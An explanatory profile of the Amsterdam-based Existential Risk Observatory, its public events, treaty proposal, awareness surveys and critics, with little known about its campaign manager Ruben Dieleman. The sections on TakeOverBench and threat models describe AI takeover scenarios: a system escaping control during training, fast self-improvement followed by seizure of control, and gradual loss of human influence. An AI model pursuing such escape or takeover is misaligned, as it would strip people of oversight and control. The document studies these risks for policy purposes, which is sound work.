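# Ruben Dieleman and the Existential Risk Observatory's public campaigning on AI

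## Who is Ruben Dieleman, and what does the Existential Risk Observatory do?

Ruben Dieleman is reportedly campaign manager at the Existential Risk Observatory, a small foundation in Amsterdam that warns the public and politicians that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. There is still no public source for that title, for when Dieleman took the post or whether Dieleman still holds it in December 2026, or for Dieleman's education, earlier work or path to the job. The foundation is much better documented, mostly by its director, Otto Barten. Its main articles and its treaty proposal are credited to Barten and his co-authors.

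An existential risk, sometimes shortened to "x-risk", is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example that doesn't involve extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory focuses mostly on AI, and its LinkedIn profile cites an estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction from all causes in the next hundred years.

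### Founding and reasoning

Otto Barten is a physicist and sustainable energy engineer by training. He worked as a consultant, and founded and sold a start-up in smart charging for electric vehicles, before he set up the Observatory in May 2021. Three months later, *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (Barten, 2021) presented the foundation to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

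In that post, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that few people work on existential risk, and that those who do understandably put research ahead of explaining it to outsiders. As a result, it said, most of the world's population has never come across the idea. The Observatory expected greater public awareness to bring more talent, funding and institutes into the field, and to lead people who already knew of the risk to give it higher priority. It also expected a wider range of people to get involved, which should make humanity's response more robust. It knew of no other organisation that specialised in informing the general public, so it reasoned that even a small group could make a difference. It also planned to study which ways of communicating work best.

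Regulation was not on that original list of benefits, but it became prominent later. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk*, an account of an evening in Amsterdam with two members of the Dutch parliament, lists support for regulation first among the expected benefits of wider awareness. By November 2024, Barten was arguing that low awareness is a major reason why lawmakers do not pass measures such as SB-1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He asked why anyone would solve a problem they do not see.

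SB-1047 is an awkward example for this because California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. The case does not refute Barten, since a governor may find a veto easier when few voters care about the subject, but it suggests that low public awareness is one obstacle among several.

The Observatory also had to answer people in its own field who feared that careless publicity would cause panic, depression and passivity, make the subject party-political, and crowd out other important topics. The Observatory replied that books and newspapers such as *The Guardian* had already brought existential risk to a general audience, and that it had looked at reactions on social media and found no significant sign of these effects. Those reactions are fairly weak evidence about depression and passivity, since people who lose hope after reading about extinction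 may well post nothing. The Observatory also accepted that some information about these risks is itself dangerous, and took precautions against spreading it.

### First targets

The Observatory first measured its success by how often major Dutch news outlets published articles that used the words "existential risk" in a relevant context. In August 2021 it set a goal of increasing the number of these articles by at least 25% before the end of March 2022. It chose the Netherlands because its founders had a network there, and it preferred traditional media to social media, at least at first.

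The Existential Risk Observatory soon reported success. By its count, Dutch national print media ran seven articles on existential risk and AI in 2021 without its involvement, and it added two opinion pieces, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam daily *Het Parool*. This was an increase of 29%, but with one piece instead of two, the increase would have been 14% and the Observatory would have missed its target. The increase also reflected only the Observatory's own placements, so it was little evidence of whether Dutch journalists had taken up the subject. Some did later. In a 2022 update, the Observatory mentioned a column on AI and existential risk in a leading newspaper, and another journalist who was planning a major article.

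The Observatory got its opinion pieces into newspapers by a method it recommended to others. It first set up a legal structure, a board and a website. It then formed alliances with academics, hired a freelance publicist with experience in journalism, and wrote the pieces with them. It approached journalists who were already interested, and when a paper turned a piece down, it submitted the piece again. It found that an academic co-author from a Dutch university gave one of the pieces extra weight. The Observatory also paid for social media campaigns that reached around 300,000 people, partly to test whether AI, climate, pandemics or personal impact was the most effective angle.

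For 2022 it replaced the percentage with a target of at least three articles in leading Dutch media and at least three in leading American media. It also aimed to raise enough funding to give the organisation some stability. It chose the Netherlands and the United States after rating six countries on "necessity" and "capacity". Necessity meant how much a country needed more awareness, which depended mainly on its influence on regulation and the size of its economy, since a large economy could fund research. Capacity meant the Observatory's chances of success in that country, given its languages, contacts and knowledge of the local press.

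| Country | Necessity | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Relatively low | Relatively high |
| Germany | Medium | Medium |
| France | Medium | Low |
| United Kingdom | Low | Medium |
| United States | High | Medium |
| China | High | Low |

The low rating for the United Kingdom looks odd in hindsight, because the British government later hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Observatory held an event just outside the grounds on the eve of the summit. The choice of the United States looks better, since by November 2024 the Observatory had placed four pieces in TIME, which identifies Barten as the foundation's director.

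The Observatory used to measure its success in articles. In a later post about funding, it urged donors to judge projects by how many people each one convinces, per dollar, that AI could make humanity extinct. This standard is more demanding than counting opinion pieces because it requires surveying readers' beliefs before and after they read.

### Staff and money

The introductory post of August 2021 lists Barten as founder and president, Joep Sauren as treasurer, and Marko van der Wal, who worked at a Dutch publishing house, as secretary. The others listed are Francesca Fleurbaay, who organised the foundation's first conference, the researchers Craig Laurie Quarg and Ben Bucknall, and Pierre Vandenberghe, who handled content marketing.

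Dieleman is not among these seven, so Dieleman probably did not hold a regular role at the Observatory in its first three months, though informal help is possible. The list does not show when Dieleman joined after that. When the list was made, the Observatory was recruiting a full-time intern and a freelance press officer, but nothing connects Dieleman with either vacancy.

Later information about the staff is incomplete. Around the time of the Amsterdam debate, the Observatory had a freelance publicist and a volunteer lobbyist, whom it did not name. In *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions*, the British futurist David Wood (2024), who moderated an online event in May 2024, thanked Barten as its lead organiser and Sauren and Jesper Heshusius as supporting organisers. Wood was thanking only the people behind that event, so his note does not show who else worked at the foundation that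 year. The Observatory's LinkedIn page lists two to ten employees.

At first the founders paid for everything and did much of the work, and the Observatory called this dependence on them a key risk. Outside funding followed in 2022. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, a critical article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, the journalist Colin van Heezik (2023) reported that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was funding the Observatory and that Barten now worked on it full-time. Van Heezik describes Barten as a student when he announced the foundation, which seems inconsistent with the Observatory's description of him as an engineer and former entrepreneur.

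### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and industry leaders signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Barten and Joep Meindertsma then wrote a joint article arguing for a pause in AI development. Meindertsma is the Dutch entrepreneur who started PauseAI, a protest movement that calls for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

The Observatory itself proposes something different, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten set out in TIME in November 2024. States would agree now on limits to AI that would take effect only once AI development reached set warning thresholds. The appeal is that governments need not agree on how near the danger is. A government that expects no such warning gives up little by signing, while one that fears an early warning gets a commitment before any country has to stop anything.

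A longer paper followed in March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten. They reviewed other people's proposals and drew up a set of recommendations, which the Observatory summarised when it announced the paper:

- States would set a threshold in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, and regulate development above it.
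- Models above the threshold would undergo audits, in which testers measure what a model can do and try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- The developers of those models would undergo audits of their security and governance.
- Cloud companies that rent out computing power would have to report to the authorities and check who their customers are.
- Inspectors would verify compliance by overseeing the supply chain for computing hardware.

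Compute is central to this because large training runs need many specialised chips. Chips are physical goods that have to be made, shipped and installed, so governments can track them more easily than software or ideas. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what matters unless the parties keep lowering it.

The three also compared legal forms. A full treaty binds its parties; a framework convention settles general principles and leaves the details to later agreements; "soft law" consists of standards that no court enforces. In a post that the Observatory shared, Wood pointed out that any of these would first require work to build scientific consensus, common standards, methods of auditing and verification, and incentives to take part. Governments could make progress on some of this work without a treaty,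 for example by supporting whistleblowers at AI companies or developing ways to check where chips are.

It is harder to judge how well the proposal would hold once a warning came. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a warning, and then agree that it had come. The country in the lead then would have the most to lose by complying. Barten discussed the temptation to break such an agreement in a May 2025 podcast episode, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*. Delaying the limits makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also means that countries must decide whether to comply when rivalry is likely to be strongest.

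### TakeOverBench and the study of threat models

The Observatory and PauseAI also released TakeOverBench.com, a website that gathers results from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, to show how far AI is from being able to take over from humans. Barten announced it as a benchmark for takeover itself, and used a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks as a starting point.

The site can show changes in AI abilities that people have reason to worry about, but a score of 100% does not mean that a takeover is under way or even possible. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to take over, and there are no past takeovers to learn from. The plots mark the level of human experts where the comparison makes sense, but a model could score above that level and still lack something a takeover requires, or become dangerous while scoring below it.

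Turning such scores into a forecast would require a threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause the harm in question. The Observatory is currently studying threat models in *Solving the Right Problem: Towards Researchers Consensus on AI Existential Threat Models*, a joint project with MIT FutureTech (a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology) and the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Barten described the study in a call for an intern and collaborators, who would examine how the choice of threat model affects technical safety work, governance, and the balance between attack and defence.

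The treaty depends on this work more than its summary suggests. The compute threshold and the audits make sense if the most likely danger is a single system that escapes control during training. But if the danger is many weaker systems that gradually take over institutions after release, a threshold for individual models could miss it altogether, and states would be watching for the wrong warning signs.

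## Which public events has the Observatory held, and what was Dieleman's part in them?

The Observatory's announcements for the events below do not name Dieleman as a speaker, host or organiser, though several name Barten as host or David Wood as moderator. The announcements are weak evidence about who did the work, because event announcements list people who will draw an audience and often leave out the staff who organise the event. Wood also did not mention Dieleman when he thanked the organisers of the May 2024 online event, including those behind the scenes. There is no public record of a talk, interview or article on AI by Dieleman, so Dieleman's views on AI are unknown.

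The work that carries the name Ruben Dieleman is about climate change. When Effective Environmentalism, a group that applies the ideas of effective altruism to environmental problems, relaunched, it introduced Dieleman and Soemano Zeijlmans, both living in the Netherlands, as its co-directors. The group wanted to reach people who cared about the environment and sympathised with effective altruism but were not active in the movement. It reasoned that these people would probably work on environmental issues anyway, so it could help them switch to a more effective career or get more done in their current one. In June 2025 Dieleman and Zeijlmans wrote a piece on climate careers for the group's newsletter. They told readers that how to spend their working time is the most important decision they will ever make, and pointed them to an updated careers guide.

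This is probably the Observatory's Dieleman, judging by the name, the country and the tie to effective altruism. But a role in a climate group is not evidence that he had any part in the Observatory's events.

### The first debate at Pakhuis de Zwijger

The Observatory started with a broader subject than AI, holding a conference on existential risks in general on 7 and 8 October 2021, with speakers from around the world. One speaker wrote in *Existential Risk Conference 7-8 Oct 2021* that their talk on biological threats drew on New Zealand's experience with Covid-19.

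By 2023 the Observatory's events were about AI. The best documented is a public debate at Pakhuis de Zwijger, a debate centre in Amsterdam. It probably took place in the first half of that year, since the venue's announcement, *Existential risks of artificial intelligence*, treats Bing Chat as new, and Microsoft launched that chatbot in February 2023.

The Existential Risk Observatory wanted to reach journalists, opinion makers, scientists and artists, who could pass the idea on and widen the "Overton window", the range of views that people can express in public without seeming absurd. It also wanted to reach politicians, who could turn concern into policy.

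The Observatory planned to put members of parliament (MPs) on stage with authorities on the subject so that the authorities could influence them. It had already contacted MPs and their assistants and had met several. In its view, articles in mainstream media, a good network and good policy proposals help to get such meetings. An MP who accepted the invitation could expect some media attention and a chance to learn about the subject.

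Two MPs whose work touched on the subject joined the panel. Queeny Rajkowski of the centre-right VVD, then the largest party in government, had a portfolio that included digitalisation, cybersecurity and the intelligence service. Lammert van Raan of the left-wing Party for the Animals covered IT, privacy, climate and energy. The other panellists were Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute; Nandi Robijns, an AI consultant at the Dutch interior ministry; and Tim Bakker, a doctoral student in AI at the University of Amsterdam. The main guest, Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the leading undergraduate textbook on AI, took part remotely.

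The evening opened with an introductory talk and clips from documentaries. Russell then spoke and took questions, and the panel followed. The moderator, who already knew the subject, asked questions that the Observatory had written and sent to the panellists beforehand. The audience could also ask questions. Before the MPs spoke, they had heard the case for concern from one of the best-known researchers in the field. Sending the questions in advance probably made the invitation easier to accept, since few politicians like surprises on a technical subject, but it also gave the organisers more control over the discussion.

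People booked all 320 seats, though some probably didn't come, as is usual when tickets are free. The Observatory advertised the event on its own social media, through the venue and in effective altruists' WhatsApp groups, so at least part of the audience already took the subject seriously. *Future Affairs*, a prominent Dutch newsletter, also mentioned the event.

The event cost less than 2,000 euros, or about six euros a seat, mostly for the venue. Two senior staff also put in roughly four weeks of full-time work, spread over about three months. At any ordinary salary, their time was worth more than all the other expenses, so a group that wants to copy the format needs staff time more than money.

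### Why the Observatory did not invite a sceptic

Several attendees told the organisers they would have preferred more of a debate, because most of the panellists agreed with one another. The Observatory could easily have invited someone who doubts that AI threatens humanity, but chose not to because it thought a sceptic might make its goals harder to achieve. It also pointed out that people can already hear the opposing position in many other debates and articles. It later judged the decision mostly right for this event, but accepted that prominent sceptics might attract more interest to a debate less focused on policy, though they might also add risk.

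The appeal to other debates is the weaker of these arguments. These two MPs may not have heard the objections or been able to answer them, even though sceptics had plenty of platforms in 2023. A politician who first hears a good objection in a committee room, from an opponent or a company's lobbyist, may drop the subject faster than one who has watched Russell respond to it.

The worry about goals makes more sense, because the Observatory openly wanted to influence the MPs. But an evening meant to influence them is closer to a briefing with an audience than to a debate. A reader of the Observatory's account made a similar point and suggested calling such events a "discussion" of what to do about the risk.

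### What followed from the debate

Both MPs proposed a follow-up meeting with the Observatory and the other panellists, and one suggested "what politics should do" as the topic. This is the best evidence that the evening had an effect, because asking for a second meeting takes more effort from a busy politician than being polite at the event.

Directly after the debate, the Observatory found the two MPs quite open to the subject, but thought they probably did not yet understand it thoroughly and that for them it was "just one of fifty issues". It hoped they would make time for more experts and use its input when they drafted parliamentary questions and motions. Before the debate, the Dutch parliament had already passed a motion asking for more research on AI safety, so the debate did not lead to that motion.

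The press also showed some interest. One journalist in the audience said that AI existential risk "is now suddenly a thing". Another interviewed Russell afterwards, and the Observatory expected a leading Dutch newspaper to publish the interview. It is hard to know how much of this interest came from the debate, since ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story. The Observatory also reported warm reactions in the effective altruists' WhatsApp groups, where one person called the event "a real motivation booster". Those reactions show that the event raised morale among people who were already interested, but they are little evidence of whether it persuaded anyone else.

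The Observatory recommended the format to others and advised them to do too much rather than too little. It argued that mistakes would most likely just reduce an event's impact, for example because journalists stay away, speakers decline or the hall is half empty. That is probably true of a single event, but a country has only a few MPs who deal with digital policy, and one who has attended a badly run event may turn down the next invitation, even if it comes from a different group.

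### Two more evenings in the Netherlands

The second evening at Pakhuis de Zwijger probably also took place in 2023. The venue announced it, under the title *AI existential risk and what to do about it*, as a discussion of how to respond to the risk, both internationally and in Dutch politics. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture, opened the evening remotely by explaining why he thought AI was an existential risk and describing his company's work. The panel included Brakel, the PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the party D66.

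Dekker-Abdulaziz had recently filed a motion asking for more scientific research on AI safety, which parliament accepted unanimously. It may be the same motion that preceded the first debate. The Observatory was now giving a platform to a politician who had already acted. That can help keep an ally active, but she needed less persuading than Rajkowski and Van Raan.

The Observatory also hosted a talk by Meindertsma. Pakhuis de Zwijger advertised an hour on his efforts to prevent disaster from AI and on how people could channel their worries and become activists, followed by drinks. The talk was therefore meant to encourage activism as well as inform the public. The Observatory's treaty proposal asks for less than PauseAI does, but the Observatory was evidently willing to help the movement find supporters. No attendance figures are public for either evening.

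### Events around the AI safety summits

In its account of the first debate, the Observatory suggested holding such events where policy was most urgently needed, naming Washington and perhaps Beijing, Brussels or London. It chose London first because the British government was about to host the summit at Bletchley Park.

On 10 October 2023, three weeks before that summit, the Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture held a free evening event at Conway Hall in London to discuss what the summit should produce and what the best and worst outcomes for humanity would be. London Futurists supported the event, and its chair, Wood, moderated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a talk, and Leahy and Sir Robert Buckland, a Conservative MP and former justice secretary, gave speeches. The panellists were the investor Jaan Tallinn, the economist Alexandra Mousavizadeh,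 the journalist Tom Ough and two policy analysts, Eva Behrens and Conjecture's Andrea Miotti.

More than 250 people attended, according to Otto Barten. The organisers' guest, Robert Buckland, publicised the event on his website in almost exactly their words, including a reference to "the extreme risk posed by AI".

The same partners held a second event on the afternoon of 31 October at Wilton Hall, just outside Bletchley Park. Barten presented it as a way for the public to take part, since only 150 people had invitations to the summit. Russell gave the main talk and Leahy replied. The eight-member panel included Tallinn, Brakel, Miotti, Mousavizadeh, the physicist Max Tegmark, the *Economist* journalist Hal Hodson and Ron Roozendaal, a deputy director-general at the Dutch interior ministry. Wood moderated again.

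Barten had first announced 300 places, but the Existential Risk Observatory's registration page for *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* offered 260. It is not known how many people came. London Futurists expected some summit participants to attend, either on the panel or in the audience, so the location may have given the organisers access to officials they could not have brought to an ordinary evening in London. But Barten had scheduled two talks and the panel discussion in an hour and a half, so each panellist can have had only a few minutes to speak.

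The Existential Risk Observatory then held a much smaller meeting at a café in The Hague, with 32 people on the guest list. It invited academics, policymakers and other experts to discuss the summit's outcome and the future of Dutch AI policy over drinks. Barten spoke about what had happened since the summit and what part the Netherlands could play, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute spoke about the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had not yet finished the Act, which suggests the meeting took place in November or early December 2023. A meeting of this size does little for public awareness, but it lets officials ask questions they might avoid in front of 250 people.

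For the next summit, in Seoul, the Observatory held its event online. Otto Barten announced it for 21 May 2024, between the summit's two days, with an opening by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a keynote by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Wood later thanked Bengio and all six panellists but not Donelan, so she may not have taken part. Tegmark and Tallinn returned as panellists, joined by Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and three journalists: Will Henshall of TIME, Arjun Ramani of *The Economist* and Stijn Bronzwaer of the Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*. Including journalists served the Observatory's aim of reaching people who inform others, since the journalists had to engage with the subject to take part.

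Viewers could submit questions and vote on them. Time ran out, and Wood later published all 88 questions. The one with the most votes was about the role of the United Nations. Another viewer asked whether an informed public or informed decision-makers mattered more; in Amsterdam, the Observatory had aimed at both. Ten of the 88 entries promoted the same idea, a "symbolic knowledge graph" that would let people inspect and change an AI system's plans, so probably fewer than 88 people were asking questions.

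Some entries were complaints. One viewer wanted the other panelists to stop interrupting the only woman on the panel, and another objected to the lack of diversity among the speakers. A third found the discussion too technical for an audience of policymakers, journalists and the general public. This last complaint matters most for the Observatory's purpose, because a famous researcher may attract that audience and then lose its attention by being too technical.

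Bengio spoke again at a debate in Paris connected with the AI Action Summit of February 2025. In *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio*, the Existential Risk Observatory complained that policymakers were discussing risks and opportunities while how to keep control over AI remained relatively neglected. Barten hosted the debate and Wood moderated it. The panel consisted of Tallinn, Billy Perrigo of TIME, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* and Emma Verhoeff, who led a team on new technologies at the Dutch foreign ministry. At one point before the event, 48 people had registered, though the final number may have been higher.

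Tallinn was on the panel at Conway Hall, at Wilton Hall, online and in Paris. The announcements introduced him as an investor and a co-founder of research organisations but did not mention his reported funding of the Observatory. He has been a prominent voice on AI risk for years and would be an obvious guest for any such event, but the audience should have known about the funding. The announcements also billed nobody as a sceptic about the danger of extinction, so the Observatory seems to have kept to the choice it made in Amsterdam.

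### The London talk of May 2026

A viewer of the 2024 event had asked how exactly AI would "kill" everyone. The Observatory addressed almost the same question at the Trafalgar Tavern in Greenwich, London, on 30 May 2026. In *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!*, it noted that many researchers consider AI an existential risk but have different scenarios in mind. Its first example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, who expects AI to improve very quickly and then seize control. Its second was the researcher Jan Kulveit, who has described people gradually losing influence as they hand over more and more of the economy and government to AI, without any single moment of takeover.

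Barten and the Observatory hosted the evening, a 45-minute talk followed by drinks, and the Observatory paid for the first two drinks. The talk was also to cover the Observatory's study of these scenarios and its work on which international agreements would suit each one. The guest list shows 119 people, more than twice the number registered for Paris when that count was made, although this event had no Turing Award winner and no summit nearby.

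## Does this kind of campaigning work, and what do its critics say?

People who have just read or watched something about AI and human extinction are more likely to name AI as a possible cause of extinction. The Observatory found this in its own surveys, and a larger experiment by other researchers also suggests this. There is much less evidence that the change lasts, and almost none that it leads to new policy.

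### The Observatory's media surveys

The Observatory ran its first surveys in December 2022. Otto Barten explained in *Paper Summary* (2023) that Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that finds participants for surveys. Each of ten groups of 50 read or watched one media item. The items included videos featuring Elon Musk and the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from *The Washington Post*, Vox and the Dutch daily *Trouw*.

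Participants answered the same questions before and after. They ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, and Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as raised if they named AI only afterwards or ranked it higher than before. By this measure, the items raised awareness in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% by item. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the century, and their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

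The study had no control group, and people who have just read an article about AI and extinction can easily guess why someone is asking them the question again. The 40% figure also doesn't subtract participants who moved AI down their list, so some of it may come from people who simply answered differently the second time.

In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. Otto Barten reported these results:

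| Media item | Awareness raised in | Rise in estimated chance of extinction by AI (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
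| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets work better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But with 50 people per item, each awareness figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which makes the results too imprecise to rank the top items. The items also differed in content. The Fox News video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI rather than arguing that AI could kill everyone.

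Neither survey measured how long the effect lasted. In late 2024, Barten nevertheless told potential donors that 34% to 50% of readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading the Observatory's articles, and that about half of this effect lasted. The claim that half lasted seems to come from outside research on opinion pieces, which the Observatory had cited in 2022. According to that research, 15% to 20% of readers change their opinion after reading one, and about half of those changes last. It is uncertain whether the same holds for a subject that most readers have never thought about.

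Survey participants also agreed to read or watch the item, while many people who come across an article in TIME skim it or skip it. Barten estimated that $35,000 would pay for about two pieces in leading media and ten supporting ones, but gave no figure for how many people read each piece to the end. A donor would need that figure to calculate the cost per person convinced.

### Awareness among Americans since 2022

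The Observatory also tracks how many Americans name AI as an extinction risk without prompting. It asks roughly 300 adults on Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI counts as aware. Answers such as "robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" does not.

By this measure, 7% were aware in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024, a figure Otto Barten was still using late that year. Barten's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the figure for December 2025. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the newest figure, from later in 2026.

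With 300 participants, the margin of error is about five points, so the rise from 24% to 34% is probably more than chance. The percentages themselves are less reliable than the rise. Peter Wildeford, who read the first survey, warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The phrase "the US public" in the titles is therefore too broad. Barten accepts that the method is rough and that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and he doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

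Other readers objected that someone may know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers more likely. The Existential Risk Observatory agreed in principle but doubted that this affects the result much, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. That reply is doubtful, since the question asks for three events, and nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic come easily to mind. If people name those instead, the surveys undercount those who have heard of the risk from AI. One reader thought that an awareness campaign had almost achieved its goal once a quarter of the public put AI in their top three. Barten thought in December 2025 that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

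It is also unclear how much the Observatory contributed to the rise. Barten himself suggested that ChatGPT caused the early increase, and that faster AI progress and heavy media coverage of "rogue AI" in the summer of 2026 caused the latest one. The effect of a few articles a year by a small foundation would be very hard to separate from the effects of these events.

### The Harvard lecture

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an event more like the Observatory's evenings. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience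 asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

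Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but these numbers are too small to show a pattern.

The main limitation is that these people chose to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already 50% before Soares began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Only one of the 89 attendees had heard nothing about the subject before. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who would never go to such a talk, the group the Observatory most needs to reach.

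The speaker co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. The second survey came directly after the event, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just heard.

Still, the study gives some reason to think that the Observatory was too cautious when it decided not to invite a sceptic to its first Amsterdam debate. Kestin raised objections as moderator, and newcomers became more worried anyway, though an opponent who believed those objections might have argued them harder.

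### From opinion to policy

For an event to change policy, the change in opinion has to last, and people have to care enough to vote differently, write to a politician or join a campaign. Politicians then have to notice, agree on a measure and pass it over the opposition of those who would lose by it. Kestin and Soares measured only the change in opinion, within about an hour of the talk.

Opinion can also be favourable for a long time without much effect. In a July 2023 poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. SB-1047 still failed the following year. Agreeing with a statement is easy, and it does not show that a voter would choose a candidate because of it.

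Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think people avoid the thought of death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between the message and their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise. This is a serious problem for the Observatory, because a campaign can make people aware of extinction risk without giving them much reason to act.

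The Observatory's best claim to an effect on policy is a motion passed by the Dutch parliament, which Otto Barten once listed among the results of its work. Given its contacts with MPs, the Observatory may well have helped, but no MP has publicly described what part it played. Even if it did help, a motion that asks for more AI safety research is much easier to support than a treaty that limits what companies may build.

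### The distraction argument in the Netherlands

Some critics think such campaigning is effective but harmful. In *De Groene Amsterdammer* of 30 November 2023, van Heezik described a movement that had put extinction on the British government's agenda but, according to its critics, served the interests of large technology companies. The main Dutch critic in the article was Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, who argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing risks. He called superintelligence a convenient frame for companies that want to avoid regulation by shifting attention to possible future problems.

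Van Heezik's British example gives this some support. In a speech shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement on extinction and promised not to rush to regulate.

Dobbe also objected to the idea that engineers can build safety into an AI system. He said there is no safe atomic bomb, or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing and in what setting. He accused the movement of pushing aside what safety engineers already know, and said there was no scientific evidence that AI would cause extinction.

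Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI replied that the lack of evidence matters less when so much is at stake. He argued that the scenarios only need to be conceivable to justify research and precautions. He also saw no conflict between concern about extinction and concern about other dangers, since people who worry about extinction pay attention to both.

In June 2023 Meindertsma helped launch an open letter that called on Dutch politicians to take control of AI. His first draft gave existential risk more space, but he expected that version to attract fewer signatures, so the final letter focused mainly on bias, disinformation and privacy. Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, two Dutch organisations that work on technology and civil rights, still refused to sign. Van Heezik put this down to how "allergic" such groups are to the subject of existential risk. The refusal suggests that campaigning about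 extinction can drive away organisations that also want stricter rules for AI companies, an effect that opinion surveys don't measure.

### Tallinn's money

Van Heezik also reported that Jaan Tallinn, a sponsor of the Observatory at the time, owned part of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic competes on its reputation for safety, so public concern about safety could help Tallinn financially. Van Heezik added that money from such investors does not prove a conspiracy, because the investors compete with one another.

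The Observatory's funding is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises donations by Tallinn and others, lists $44,000 from Tallinn for the Observatory's general support in the first half of 2022. It lists no other grant to the Observatory in its rounds from 2022 to 2026. For comparison, its 2026 round includes $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI Global.

In late 2024 Barten named two other past funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations. Tallinn has given the Long-Term Future Fund more than two million dollars through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so more of his money may have reached the Observatory indirectly. Barten described all the support as fairly modest, and the Observatory then had enough money for about five months, which gave it a reason to keep its donors happy. But it campaigns for limits that would bind Anthropic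 as well as its competitors, so it doesn't seem to be serving Tallinn's interests as an Anthropic shareholder.

### AlgorithmWatch's version

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights, restated the criticism in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people. The result outweighs any harm to people alive now, so anyone who accepts the calculation will always put present harms second.

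The Observatory can make its case without this calculation, because people alive today have reason enough to care if the chance of extinction in the next hundred years is anywhere near the one in six it cites. But its case then depends heavily on that estimate, and Müller and Spielkamp point out that probabilities for unprecedented events are personal judgments that, unlike the odds of a coin toss, can't be checked by repeated trials.

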